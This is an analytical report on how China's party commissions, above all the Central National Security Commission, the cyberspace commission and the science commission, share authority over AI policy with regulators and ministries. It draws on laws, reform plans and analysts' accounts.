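# China's Central National Security Commission and the division of authority over AI policy

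## The party commissions, their offices and their leaders

The Central National Security Commission (CNSC) is the Chinese Communist Party's highest body for security policy below the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the party. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs it. Two other party commissions, one for the internet and one for science, also handle artificial intelligence, as do a handful of government ministries. How these bodies divide authority over AI is hard to determine, mainly because the CNSC publishes so little. Official documents show who founded each commission and where most of their offices are housed. Outsiders rely on press reports and inference to identify the members and some of the chairs.

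### How a party commission works

China has parallel party and government hierarchies. The party hierarchy rises from the Central Committee through the Politburo to the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the government and oversees the ministries. The party directs the government, but that alone doesn't settle disputes between ministries, which hold equal rank and cannot give each other orders. AI policy involves industry, policing, research and censorship, so no single ministry can claim authority over all of it.

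The party usually gets around this problem with a commission, a body of the Central Committee in which a few very senior leaders and the heads of the departments concerned settle a policy that all of those departments must then follow. The party also uses "leading groups", an older and less formal version of commissions. Commission members have other full-time jobs, so they rely heavily on the commission's office, whose permanent staff prepare decisions and then check on the ministries' progress in carrying them out.

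In May 2023 the CNSC approved a directive on educating the public about national security. That summer the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, opened an account on the messaging app WeChat and began publicising alleged cases of American espionage. Sheena Greitens (2023), in *New Leaders in “National” Security after China’s 20th Party Congress*, links the account to both the directive and a newly revised Counter-Espionage Law, so the commission's decision was probably not the only cause.

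Some party commissions rely on an existing government body for their office. According to *Security* (2024), one of Asia Society's guides to Chinese politics, the commission on law-based governance has its office in the Ministry of Justice, and the audit commission uses the National Audit Office. The science commission follows the same model. The internet commission's office also acts as a government regulator under a second name. The CNSC has its own office, with no ministry attached.

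Five government bodies come up repeatedly alongside the commissions:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planning agency and, despite its name, not a party commission.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, telecommunications, software and many technical standards.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) does intelligence and counter-intelligence work at home and abroad.
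- The Ministry of Public Security runs most of the police and has some duties for the security of public computer networks.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts China's diplomacy.

### The Central National Security Commission

The idea of a national security commission is older than Xi. Jiang Zemin, then the party's leader, took an interest in the American National Security Council during a 1997 visit to the United States, but the party shelved the proposal for fear of giving one man too much power. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Chinese agencies were slow to get information to the leadership. The party then set up a smaller leading group for security crises. Xi revived the larger plan, and a Central Committee meeting decided in November 2013 to create the commission, which first met in April 2014.

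Those dates are public, but the motives are a matter of interpretation. Asia Society thinks Xi wanted to take the security apparatus away from rivals, make agencies that guarded their own information work together, and make the party better at withstanding threats.

Xi has chaired the CNSC since its first meeting. The premier and the chairman of the national legislature's standing committee serve as its two vice-chairs. Li Qiang and Zhao Leji held those posts in 2024. The director of the party's General Office, which runs the leadership's daily business, also directs the CNSC's office. Cai Qi holds both positions. *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026) still listed the General Office among his posts in June 2026.

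Cai's role at the CNSC in 2026 is therefore inferred from his job at the General Office. The inference is fairly safe, since both of his predecessors there under Xi also ran the CNSC's office. In November 2023 Greitens thought it was unclear whether one person still held both positions, but by July 2024 Asia Society treated it as settled that one person did.

A Standing Committee member with several other jobs is unlikely to manage a staff day to day. In comparable party offices, an "executive deputy director" with the rank of a minister does that work. At the CNSC this was Liu Haixing, a career diplomat and French specialist who joined the office in 2017 and reached ministerial rank in 2022. Caixin Global's *China Names Security Veteran Liu Haixing to Lead Party's International Department* (2025) reported his move to the department that handles relations with foreign political parties. It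 is unclear who has run the CNSC's office day to day since then. From 2018 to 2022, Chen Wenqing was both an executive deputy director there and minister of state security, which gave the MSS a direct link to the office. Asia Society's 2024 profile of the next minister, Chen Yixin, lists no such post.

The party has not published the commission's full membership, its staff numbers or a complete account of its powers. Asia Society calls the commission "opaque even by Beijing's standards" and reports that its members are thought to include about half the Politburo and most of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Greitens writes that Wang Huning, the Standing Committee's specialist in ideology, reportedly has a seat.

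The military half of that estimate, which dates from July 2024, is now unreliable. By January 2026, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), purges had left only two of the Central Military Commission's original seven members in good standing, one of them Xi. If officers sit on the CNSC because of their military posts, which is likely but unconfirmed, Xi's purges have removed most of its uniformed members as well.

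Provinces, cities and counties also have national security commissions, which focus more on domestic threats such as protest and dissent. The local party chief can chair the commission. Greitens notes, for example, that Zhang Guoqing, now a vice-premier, chaired Liaoning's commission when he was the province's party secretary.

The doctrine behind the CNSC is holistic national security (also translated as "comprehensive" national security), which Xi introduced in 2014. It extends security far beyond defence and policing. Asia Society counts at least 16 domains, including the military, politics, the economy, culture, technology, cyberspace, biology, nuclear matters, the deep sea and the polar regions. AI is not a separate domain in that count, but it plainly belongs under technology and cyberspace. In his report to the October 2022 party congress, Xi said that national security should "permeate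 every aspect and the whole process" of governance.

Under the doctrine's standard formula, officials should coordinate security and growth rather than put security first in every case. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, an article in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Chen Yixin (2026) calls this a major principle of the party's governance and points out that the Central Committee made it a guiding principle for the five-year plan that began in 2026. A doctrine this broad gives a security body a reason to take an interest in almost any policy, including AI policy, so it is poor evidence that the CNSC decided any particular one.

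### The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (CCAC) is the party commission for the internet, cybersecurity and digital policy. Xi created it as a leading group in February 2014, two months before the CNSC first met, and raised it to a commission in March 2018.

Xi was also its first chair. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024) says he "reportedly handed over the reins" to Cai Qi in 2023. The handover is uncertain because the story came from unnamed sources quoted in the Hong Kong press about a year later, in 2024.

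The CCAC's office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a single organisation with two names. Within the party it is the commission's office, and within the government it is the country's chief internet regulator. Zhuang Rongwen has led it since 2018. He was still in post on 1 December 2026, when the CAC's website published Zhuang (2026), *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an essay on governing the online environment. The byline gives his three titles: director of the CCAC's office, director of the CAC and deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The last title reflects the origins of the CAC, which regulates Chinese chatbots, in the censorship system.

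More is known about the CCAC's early membership than about the CNSC's. On a 2014 list, Xi was chair and the premier was one of two deputies. The members included the heads of the NDRC and MIIT, the ministers of public security, foreign affairs, finance and education, the central bank governor, the party secretary of the science ministry and senior military officers. Nearly all of them have since left office, but the list still shows which departments were represented. If that mix has stayed roughly the same, most of the ministries with a stake in AI have a seat.

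### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC) is the youngest of the three. The party and the State Council announced it in March 2023 as part of a joint plan to reorganise their institutions. It absorbed a party leading group on national laboratories and three national leading groups on science policy. Asia Society judged that this considerably weakened the State Council's influence over science policy relative to the party's. The commission first met on 10 July 2023, but The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, noted that state media did not report the meeting until 21 August.

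A July 2024 Asia Society guide names Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, as the CSTC's director. It says only that Li Qiang, Wang Huning and Cai Qi "likely" have deputy roles. It also lists Ding among those likely deputies two sentences before calling him the director, which suggests that public evidence was thin more than a year after the commission's founding.

The commission's office is in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), where Yin Hejun was minister in 2024. Analysts disagree about how this affected the ministry. The Diplomat saw it as a demotion, because MOST used to plan China's science strategy and would now do the paperwork for the party body that had taken over the planning. Asia Society expected the ministry to gain influence from hosting the office, even though the same reform removed several of its lesser duties. Both can be right, since a ministry can lose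 the final say over strategy and still gain influence by drafting papers for a Standing Committee member. Which effect is larger depends on how much the commission changes those drafts, which outsiders don't see.

### Offices with and without a public face

The CAC and MOST issue documents under their own names, so a company or a foreign government can read them and write to the body responsible. Personnel changes are also public. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) announced on 20 September that Zhang Yongjun had replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the CAC. Zhuang's December essay says that the regulator's targets used to be mainly information and now extend to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

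The CNSC's office has no second name as a ministry or regulator and issues no rules to the public. Outsiders get only an occasional readout, the official summary of a closed meeting, usually through the state news agency Xinhua. When senior security officials speak about AI, they speak for a ministry. In September 2026, for instance, Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) identified Chen as minister of state security. Chen may have been stating a position that the CNSC had already agreed, but the ministerial title doesn't show whether that was the case.

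This makes it misleading to compare these bodies by counting their published AI documents. The CAC and the ministries have published far more than the CNSC, but that would be true whether the CNSC had quietly approved every document or had never discussed AI at all. Evidence of its role has to come from other sources, such as laws that assign it powers, readouts that mention AI, and officials' descriptions of its decisions.

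### The posts of Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang

Two members of the Standing Committee connect the three commissions. One is Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the party. He directs the CNSC's office because he directs the party's General Office, and according to press reports he chairs the CCAC. Greitens notes that Cai is the first Standing Committee member since the Mao era to direct the General Office. He worked with Xi in Fujian in the 1980s and again in Zhejiang in the 2000s, and was a deputy director of the CNSC's office in its first years. In June 2026 he also became head of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The latest official notice of his rank, Xinhua's *Senior CPC official visits prominent experts* (2026), was published on 3 August and describes a visit to scientists at the seaside resort of Beidaihe. It lists his seats on the Standing Committee and the Secretariat, which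 handles the Politburo's routine work, but mentions neither commission.

Ding Xuexiang ranked sixth in 2024. He trained as a mechanical engineer, spent about fifteen years at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later became one of Xi's closest aides. He held the General Office and CNSC office jobs before Cai. As executive vice-premier, he took charge of science, technology and education within the State Council and also became chair of the CSTC. Asia Society observes that in earlier governments the science portfolio went to an ordinary vice-premier or a lower-ranking state councillor.

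## What the laws and reform plans assign to each body, and where they overlap

Two Chinese laws give the CNSC authority over security policy, but neither names it. The National Security Law of 2015 assigns the leading role to "the Centre's national security leading body", in the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2015). The Data Security Law of 2021 uses the same Chinese phrase. It is safe to infer that the phrase refers to the CNSC, because the party has no other central body for national security as a whole and the legislature passed the first law about fifteen months after the commission's first meeting.

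### The CNSC's legal powers

Article 5 of the National Security Law makes the leading body responsible for deciding and coordinating national security work. It draws up the national security strategy and related major policies, and guides departments in carrying them out. Departments must send it regular assessments of security risks (Article 56). When a major event endangers national security, departments respond under its overall direction (Article 63). It can't declare a state of emergency or war, because Article 64 leaves those decisions to the legislature and the State Council.

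These are powers over officials, and nothing in the law expressly lets the commission license a product or fine a company. Its authority to coordinate "major affairs" is vague enough, though, that it could probably intervene in a single important case. Article 59 provides for security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and network products, but Article 60 leaves those reviews to central departments. AI does not appear in the law, and the closest provision is Article 24, which commits the state to developing strategic technologies that are "indigenous, controllable".

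The Data Security Law repeats the Article 5 formula for data and adds something more concrete. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the leading body must also set up a "national data security work coordination mechanism", an arrangement for getting departments to work together. The mechanism has two jobs:

- It coordinates departments as they draw up catalogues of "important data", meaning data that needs special protection because a leak, theft or alteration could do serious harm (Article 21).
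- It coordinates their work on gathering and analysing information about data risks and issuing early warnings (Article 22).

AI developers train models on data, so this mechanism is the clearest link in public law between the CNSC and the everyday regulation of AI. The Data Security Law doesn't specify who chairs the mechanism, which departments belong to it or where its office is. Article 29 of the State Council's later regulations on network data also covers its work on the catalogues. The Data Security Law had already mandated the mechanism's establishment, although the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations* describes the later regulations as doing so.

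### What the Data Security Law leaves to the CAC

Article 6 of the same law divides up daily supervision. Regulators for industry, telecommunications, finance, health, education and technology each oversee data security in their own sector, and the police and state security organs do so within their own duties. The CAC coordinates "network data security" and related regulation. Under Article 31, it also writes most of the rules on sending important data abroad, jointly with other departments.

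The law doesn't name the CAC either, but calls it the "national cybersecurity and informatization department", which DigiChina notes is a common way of referring to it. In this case outsiders can check the identification, because the CAC uses these powers in its own name. In July 2022, for instance, it issued the rules translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), under which it reviews certain transfers of data out of China.

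### The CAC's powers over AI

The Cybersecurity Law, which dates from 2016, gained an article on AI when the legislature amended it in October 2025. The changes took effect in January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the new provision as Article 20. It commits the state to:

- support basic AI research and work on algorithms
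- build up training data and computing power
- improve ethical norms
- strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision.

Article 20 refers only to "the state" and does not assign the work it describes to a particular agency. The CAC can claim the supervision work by citing Article 9, which puts it in charge of coordinating cybersecurity, but MOST, MIIT or the NDRC could just as easily cite Article 20 to support their own work on research or computing power. Article 3 of the amended law also requires cybersecurity work to follow the party's leadership and holistic national security. This links the law to the CNSC's doctrine but does not give the commission a task.

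The CAC's more specific powers over AI come from regulations that rank below laws. Under its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people must file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC issued with six other bodies in 2023, apply the same filing duty to chatbots and similar services with that kind of influence, and also require a security assessment. They exempt models that a company or laboratory develops but does not offer to the public in China. The CAC and its provincial offices test generative models before accepting a filing, so in practice the requirement works much like a licence.

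### Cybersecurity reviews

The CAC also reviews purchases, data handling and foreign share listings that might threaten national security. These reviews became widely known in 2021, when the CAC opened one into the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing just after Didi listed its shares in the United States. The CAC then revised the rules to cover foreign listings explicitly.

In DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022), the CCAC leads cybersecurity review. Under it, the CAC works with twelve other bodies: the NDRC, MIIT, the MSS, the police ministry, the finance and commerce ministries, the central bank, and the regulators for markets, broadcasting, securities, state secrets and cryptography. MOST is not on the list, and the measures do not mention the CNSC at all.

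The office that conducts the reviews is inside the CAC. Once a company files, the office has ten working days to decide whether a review is necessary, then thirty to complete the preliminary review, or forty-five in a complex case. The other bodies have fifteen working days to comment on its draft conclusion. If they all agree, the office tells the company the result. If they disagree, the case goes into a special procedure that usually takes up to ninety working days, and the CAC needs the CCAC's approval for the final conclusion.

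So if the MSS thought that a listing endangered national security and the commerce ministry did not, the CCAC would settle the matter. A reader of the National Security Law might have expected such a dispute to go to the CNSC. The arrangement also favours the CAC, which conducts the review and, as the CCAC's office, presumably prepares the CCAC's papers on the dispute. It is not known whether the CCAC's members ever discuss such a case. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* describes the commission as secretive and says that outsiders know little about how it works.

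### The 2023 reform plan

The CSTC's mandate comes from the March 2023 reform plan. In the translation by CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the commission has these functions:

- to coordinate the building of a national innovation system and the reform of science institutions
- to deliberate on major strategies, plans and policies for science and technology
- to resolve major strategic problems in the field
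- to decide on national strategic tasks and major research projects
- to plan the network of national laboratories and similar institutions
- to coordinate the integration of military and civilian technology.

The plan also put the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, an expert committee that used to answer to the State Council, under the CSTC. The plan doesn't mention AI.

Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* that the CSTC can issue authoritative documents in its own name, which the leading groups before it could not. They expected its military role to be limited, with weapons-related work staying under a separate party commission on military-civil fusion and a group attached to the Central Military Commission. They also expected Xi to chair the CSTC, but that forecast has not held up.

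MOST kept its responsibility for basic research, national laboratories, major national science projects, technology transfer, international cooperation and science prizes. The plan strengthened its role in strategy and coordination but took away a good deal of its hands-on work. The table lists the transfers in Xinhua's *Plan for the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (2023), with 2022 budgets from Naughton and colleagues.

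| What MOST gave up | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Planning for high-tech industry, and oversight of high-tech zones and technology markets | MIIT |
| Science planning for agriculture | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Science planning for social development | NDRC, the environment ministry, the National Health Commission and others |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
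| High-tech research centre (13.3 billion yuan) and a centre for sustainable development research (5.6 billion yuan) | National Natural Science Foundation |
| Biotechnology centre (2.9 billion yuan) | National Health Commission |
| Rural technology centre (2.2 billion yuan) | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |

For AI, the first row probably matters most, because it moved the planning of high-tech industry to the ministry that already dealt with software and telecommunications. The transfer was also a large loss for MOST. In 2020 the 169 high-tech zones produced 13.3 percent of China's GDP, and their firms accounted for about half of all corporate research spending. Naughton and colleagues reported in mid-2023 that, by some accounts, the ministries were still contesting the transfer.

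The four centres in the table evaluate and manage research projects. Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) explains that MOST would stop taking part in decisions on individual projects and instead supervise the institutions that make them. However, MOST still manages the National Natural Science Foundation, which received nearly four-fifths of the money in the table. The ministry therefore lost direct control of those funds but kept some influence over the body that distributes them.

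The plan also created the National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages. According to the full Chinese text of the plan, the new agency's job is to develop basic rules for data, promote the sharing and use of data, and plan the digital economy. It took over several duties that the CAC had held as the CCAC's office, including the "Digital China" plan, smart cities and the sharing of important national information resources. From the NDRC itself it took the national big data strategy and the planning of digital infrastructure. The transferred duties don't include data security, so the CAC lost part of its role in promoting the use of data, which AI developers need, but kept its role in policing that use.

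### Where the mandates overlap

The CNSC and the CAC overlap on data security. The Data Security Law covers records in any form, while the CAC coordinates only "network data", roughly electronic data that passes through or comes from computer networks. This distinction is of little use for AI, since almost any training dataset falls into both categories. The two bodies are easier to distinguish by level, since the CNSC handles strategy and major matters and the CAC handles routine coordination. But this division is not clear-cut either, because the CAC has its own coordination mechanism. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* describes how the CAC will run it with the telecommunications and police authorities, so that agencies share their annual inspection plans and avoid duplicating work. It is narrower than the mechanism under the CNSC, but both deal with data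 risks, and it is unclear how officials are supposed to connect them.

The CNSC and the CCAC overlap on security reviews of technology. The Cybersecurity Review Measures are based partly on the National Security Law, but disputed cases go to the CCAC. Article 24 of the Data Security Law requires a national security review of data handling that may affect national security and makes the decision final, but it doesn't name the reviewing agency. The CAC's reviews cover at least some of this data handling. The Cybersecurity Review Measures also require companies to comply with any other state rules on data security review, so a different body could run a second process.

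The CSTC, the NDRC and the CNSC all have a role in strategic technology. The CSTC chooses national research projects. The NDRC plans the economy and manages the National Data Administration. Some analysts say it also coordinates AI policy, though no published document sets out how. The CNSC can also be involved because it controls national security strategy and the National Security Law calls for controllable technology. Unlike cybersecurity reviews, this area has no published procedure for settling disagreements.

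Assigning security to the CNSC and development to the other two bodies would not separate their roles either. Naughton and colleagues see the CSTC as driven by security from the start and compare it with the commission that directed China's nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. According to China's State Council, State Councilor Xiao Jie justified the reform to legislators partly by citing foreign "containment and suppression". The overlap may be smaller for AI products than for advanced chips, though. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, quoted by Naughton and colleagues, argued that companies were already driving AI applications and that the state should protect this rather than bring everything into a national programme.

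### An example: one company and four approvals

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large language model partly on hospital records, with help from a state research grant. It releases the model as a chatbot, attracts several million users and decides to list its shares in New York.

The Data Security Law covers the hospital records. Health officials decide whether such records belong in their catalogue of important data, and the mechanism under the CNSC coordinates that work. If the records are in the catalogue, the company must put someone in charge of data security and send regular risk assessments to its regulator. For the small class of "core national data", violations that endanger national security can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan. The CNSC's stated role at this step is indirect. It can influence what goes into the catalogue through the mechanism, while regulators check the company.

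Under the 2023 reform plan, the CSTC decides which research tasks are national priorities, and MOST oversees the system that funds them. A specialised agency then evaluates the company's grant application. That agency could well be the high-tech research centre, which managed most of the main projects in the national research programme before it moved to the National Natural Science Foundation. The plan doesn't give the CNSC any part in this process.

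Before the public release, the generative AI measures require the company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. They also require training data to come from lawful sources, so the hospital records could come up again, this time with a different regulator. Neither the measures nor the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law states a role for the CNSC.

The New York listing triggers a cybersecurity review because the company holds the personal information of more than a million users. The company must apply to the CAC's review office before it submits its papers to the foreign exchange. The office considers, among other things, whether the listing could let a foreign government control or misuse important data or large amounts of personal information. The securities regulator, which has its own filing process for foreign listings, takes part in the review,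 as does the MSS, an intelligence service. If the agencies disagree, the CCAC makes the final decision. The CNSC again has no stated role.

The company might avoid the automatic review by listing in Hong Kong. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, noted in January 2022 that the Chinese word for "foreign" in the rule may not cover Hong Kong, though he had seen no official confirmation. The company could still face a review, because any body in the review system can propose one on national security grounds, and it goes ahead if the CCAC approves.

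The CNSC could also become involved if officials decided that an incident was a major event endangering national security, as they might if the hospital records reached a foreign intelligence service. Article 63 of the National Security Law would then put the response under the CNSC's direction. The law doesn't define such an event, so senior officials have a lot of freedom to decide when a problem with an AI company becomes one.

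## Four readings of who decides AI policy

The laws and reform plans don't show which body decides when several have a claim to authority over the same AI issue. Analysts of Chinese technology policy have given three answers: regulators and ministries decide most things themselves, Xi splits the authority on purpose, or the party has taken over the big decisions through the CSTC. A fourth answer, that the CNSC makes the final decision, is an inference from what scholars of Chinese security policy write about the commission in general.

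### The CNSC has the last word when AI is a security matter

The argument starts from the CNSC's rank. In January 2014 the Politburo called it a "deliberative and decision-making coordination agency" that answers to the Politburo and its Standing Committee. *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* (Wuthnow 2022) contrasts it with the security leading group it replaced, which met only when needed and had no permanent staff. As the CNSC's chairman, Xi can set the security agenda and pass it down through the local commissions, which meet two or three times a year to go over decisions from above.

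The CNSC's leaders also outrank any minister or regulator. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, counted Cai Qi as a third vice-chair in May 2023, alongside Li Qiang and Zhao Leji, although Asia Society later listed only two. By Greitens's count, four of the Standing Committee's seven members lead the commission. The security guide in Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks it among the most powerful party commissions because of its senior membership.

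The doctrine of holistic national security, which already covers technology, extends that rank to AI. Wuthnow writes that most party and state bodies now support some part of national security work. MERICS (2021), a German research institute on China, wrote that the CNSC coordinates all national security work and priorities. Greitens adds that the themes Xi raises at the commission's meetings serve as a roadmap for policy, and AI governance was one of them in May 2023. If AI is a security matter and the CNSC coordinates all security matters, then the CAC, MOST and the NDRC should defer to it on AI.

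None of these authors draws that conclusion. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley 2025) comes closest. It revises the older theory of fragmented authoritarianism, in which ministries, provinces and firms compete and bargain, and policy reflects their interests as much as Beijing's. Bartley thinks this still describes sectors where growth comes first, but that the party "asserts vertical control" over technologies it considers strategically vital, including AI. The main example is semiconductors. Beijing wanted China to make 70 percent of its chips at home by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at 30 percent, and local governments had been pursuing economic returns rather than the centre's security goals.

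Bartley argues about the party as a whole and doesn't mention the CNSC. The two policy documents Bartley cites as signs of tighter central coordination came from MIIT and from a group of ministries led by MOST, so they are evidence of centralisation under the ministries.

Another problem with the argument from rank is that the CNSC isn't the only high-ranking commission. The Chinese term that Wuthnow translates for the CNSC is almost identical to the one Naughton and colleagues give for the CSTC. The technology guide in Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes another commission, the one for "comprehensively deepening reforms", as arguably the country's most influential policymaking body. Wuthnow lists the unclear division of labour between party commissions as one possible weakness of the security system.

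At least one Chinese analyst seems to have seen the same weakness. Lau (2025), in a digest of Chinese policy writing, reports that Fu Xiaoqiang wanted tighter coordination between the CNSC and the CSTC. Fu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the MSS. His advice would make less sense if the CNSC already directed the CSTC on security questions, but the digest's one-line summary of it is weak evidence.

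### Regulators and ministries govern, and the commissions approve

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, and their governments planned a dialogue on AI. Matt Sheehan, who has written on Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, then described the Chinese bureaucracy for an American audience in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He divides the work on AI policy mainly among four bodies.

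The CAC is the regulator, and it has led the writing of rules on algorithms, chatbots, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. For most of the past five years it was concerned with political content, but in roughly the last two it has also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. Much of the detail comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says TC260 in effect writes the standards that the CAC enforces. In 2025 TC260 helped produce a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control, and Sheehan expects its new AI safety working group to become important in how China handles frontier AI (the most capable models).

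MIIT leads on industrial uses of AI and provides much of the testing and technical work behind the CAC's rules. MOST advises the leadership on science and funds major projects. People there call it "the OSTP of China", after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. MOST was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI plan, but it has been less involved in domestic regulation since 2023. It led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but MIIT took the lead when these became a formal regulation in 2025.

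The NDRC's role is the most surprising. Before 2023, its AI policy work was mostly planning computing infrastructure. Then ChatGPT showed how far China was behind the United States, just after a two-year crackdown on Chinese technology companies, and the leadership reconsidered how tightly to control them. According to Sheehan, the leadership apparently made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy across the ministries.

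The leadership never announced this role for the NDRC. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a cross-government working group, but can't confirm this and doesn't know how well the coordination works. There is some public evidence of the role. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key AI regulations, and it leads the implementation of "AI+", the State Council's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy. The NDRC is also well connected. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic talks with Washington, used to run it, and in mid-2026 one of his protégés, Zheng Shanjie, was in charge.

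In Sheehan's account, real political power lies with the party, and the bodies above the ministries, including the party commissions, matter a great deal for "political direction and approval" but aren't usually involved in the details of what a regulation requires. This fits the argument in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) that since 2017 AI policy has swung between control and growth as leaders' view of China's technological and economic position has changed. Leaders would choose the balance, and the agencies would work out what it means for a chatbot company. Giving an economic planning agency more say in 2023 would be one way to move the balance towards growth.

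This view fits the documents, since almost all of China's AI regulations come from the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries. It also has a plausible route from regulator to leadership, through the CCAC. Sheehan writes that Cai Qi now chairs that commission, while Cory, testifying in April 2026, still named Xi as chair. Sheehan's version is probably right, because it is later and agrees with the earlier press reports.

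Sheehan mentions no role in AI for the CNSC, but does mention one for the MSS, in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities. The omission is weak evidence that the CNSC has no role. Sheehan says that the piece's charts leave out most of the commissions to which the ministries report, and that parts of the text are "(informed) speculation". Sheehan is also asking whom Americans should talk to, so the piece is more likely to cover bodies that talk to foreigners, which the CNSC rarely does.

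### Xi splits the authority on purpose

Asia Society's July 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes China's system for governing AI as "fragmented by design". Agencies push overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. Since the 2022 party congress, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders rather than put all of AI under one of them.

The main division is between Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang. Cai handles security and information control and holds posts in both the CNSC and the CCAC. Asia Society expects warnings about AI raised through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly because Cai sits above the CAC. Ding is responsible for development, including economic planning, public finance, innovation policy and the CSTC.

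Below them, lines of authority overlap. The NDRC is formally in Ding's portfolio, but He Lifeng's network remains influential there. Another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, oversees industry and influences computing infrastructure and hardware standards through MIIT. The armed forces have their own channel for identifying useful commercial technology. On this account, only Xi can settle a serious dispute, and the others compete to influence his views on AI.

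Asia Society's other main idea is the "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test advanced AI models often lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power often can't do the testing. Its American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models from the leading companies under voluntary agreements but can't block a release.

China's expertise in frontier AI risk is mostly in research institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing these risks in 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Several such institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network and does no testing of its own. Asia Society doubts that the institutes have the authority to define national security priorities, or the police links needed to test models under classified conditions.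 It concludes that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier AI risk and has authority across all the fields involved, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and military use.

The CAC still requires security assessments before Chinese models are released to the public, and Sheehan recommends the CAC as the best counterpart for talks on testing frontier models. But it built its system around content, and its powers don't extend to the military or to most of biosecurity. Sheehan gives more weight to how far the CAC has widened its interests, while Asia Society gives more weight to how much remains outside them.

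Cory reaches a similar view in studying data policy, where the agencies' authorities "overlap, compete, and in some cases remain deliberately ambiguous". Cory cites the split between the CAC and the National Data Administration, and a January 2026 CAC draft on classifying financial data, which would in effect override the central bank's five-level system.

Such cases are good evidence of rivalry, but not of an intention to create it. Xi does have a motive for dividing power, and there are precedents. Wuthnow, for example, describes how Xi weakened the party commission that oversees the police and courts by no longer giving its head a seat on the Standing Committee. On the other hand, Asia Society finds much the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where no single leader designed it. AI touches so many fields that authority over it might have ended up scattered across the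 Chinese bureaucracy even if nobody had planned it.

The CNSC plays a small part in Asia Society's account, which names the MSS, the police ministry and the military as handling the security side of AI. It mentions the CNSC only as one of Cai's posts, so the commission's importance depends on how much he uses it.

### The party took over the big decisions on science

The last answer concerns research and funding more than product regulation. Naughton and colleagues argue that the 2023 reform moved the main role in designing science policy from the State Council to the party. They call the CSTC "triply upgraded" from the leading groups it absorbed, because it is a full commission, belongs to the party and combines their missions. Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023) calls the commission the highest authority in science policymaking, with jurisdiction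 over MOST. *(Re)Centralization* (2024), a joint report by MERICS and the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), lists the commission among the signs that Xi is pulling power back to the centre.

MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) explains how this might work in practice. Leading groups often failed because they had to coordinate agencies of roughly equal rank. The CSTC can allocate money, and when MOST issues a document as the CSTC's office, other ministries will assume that the Standing Committee is behind it. By late 2024, MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had all adopted guidelines that stressed the CSTC's oversight of national research projects. A ministry that wanted central research funds had to fit its projects to the commission's priorities.

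Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together more of the commission's activity from local governments and ministries. It seemed to meet about once a quarter. It had approved plans for innovation zones in Beijing and Shanghai and a national megaproject on deep-earth exploration and mining, and had reviewed the rules for central funding of local science. Its office had approved a new laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil drilling.

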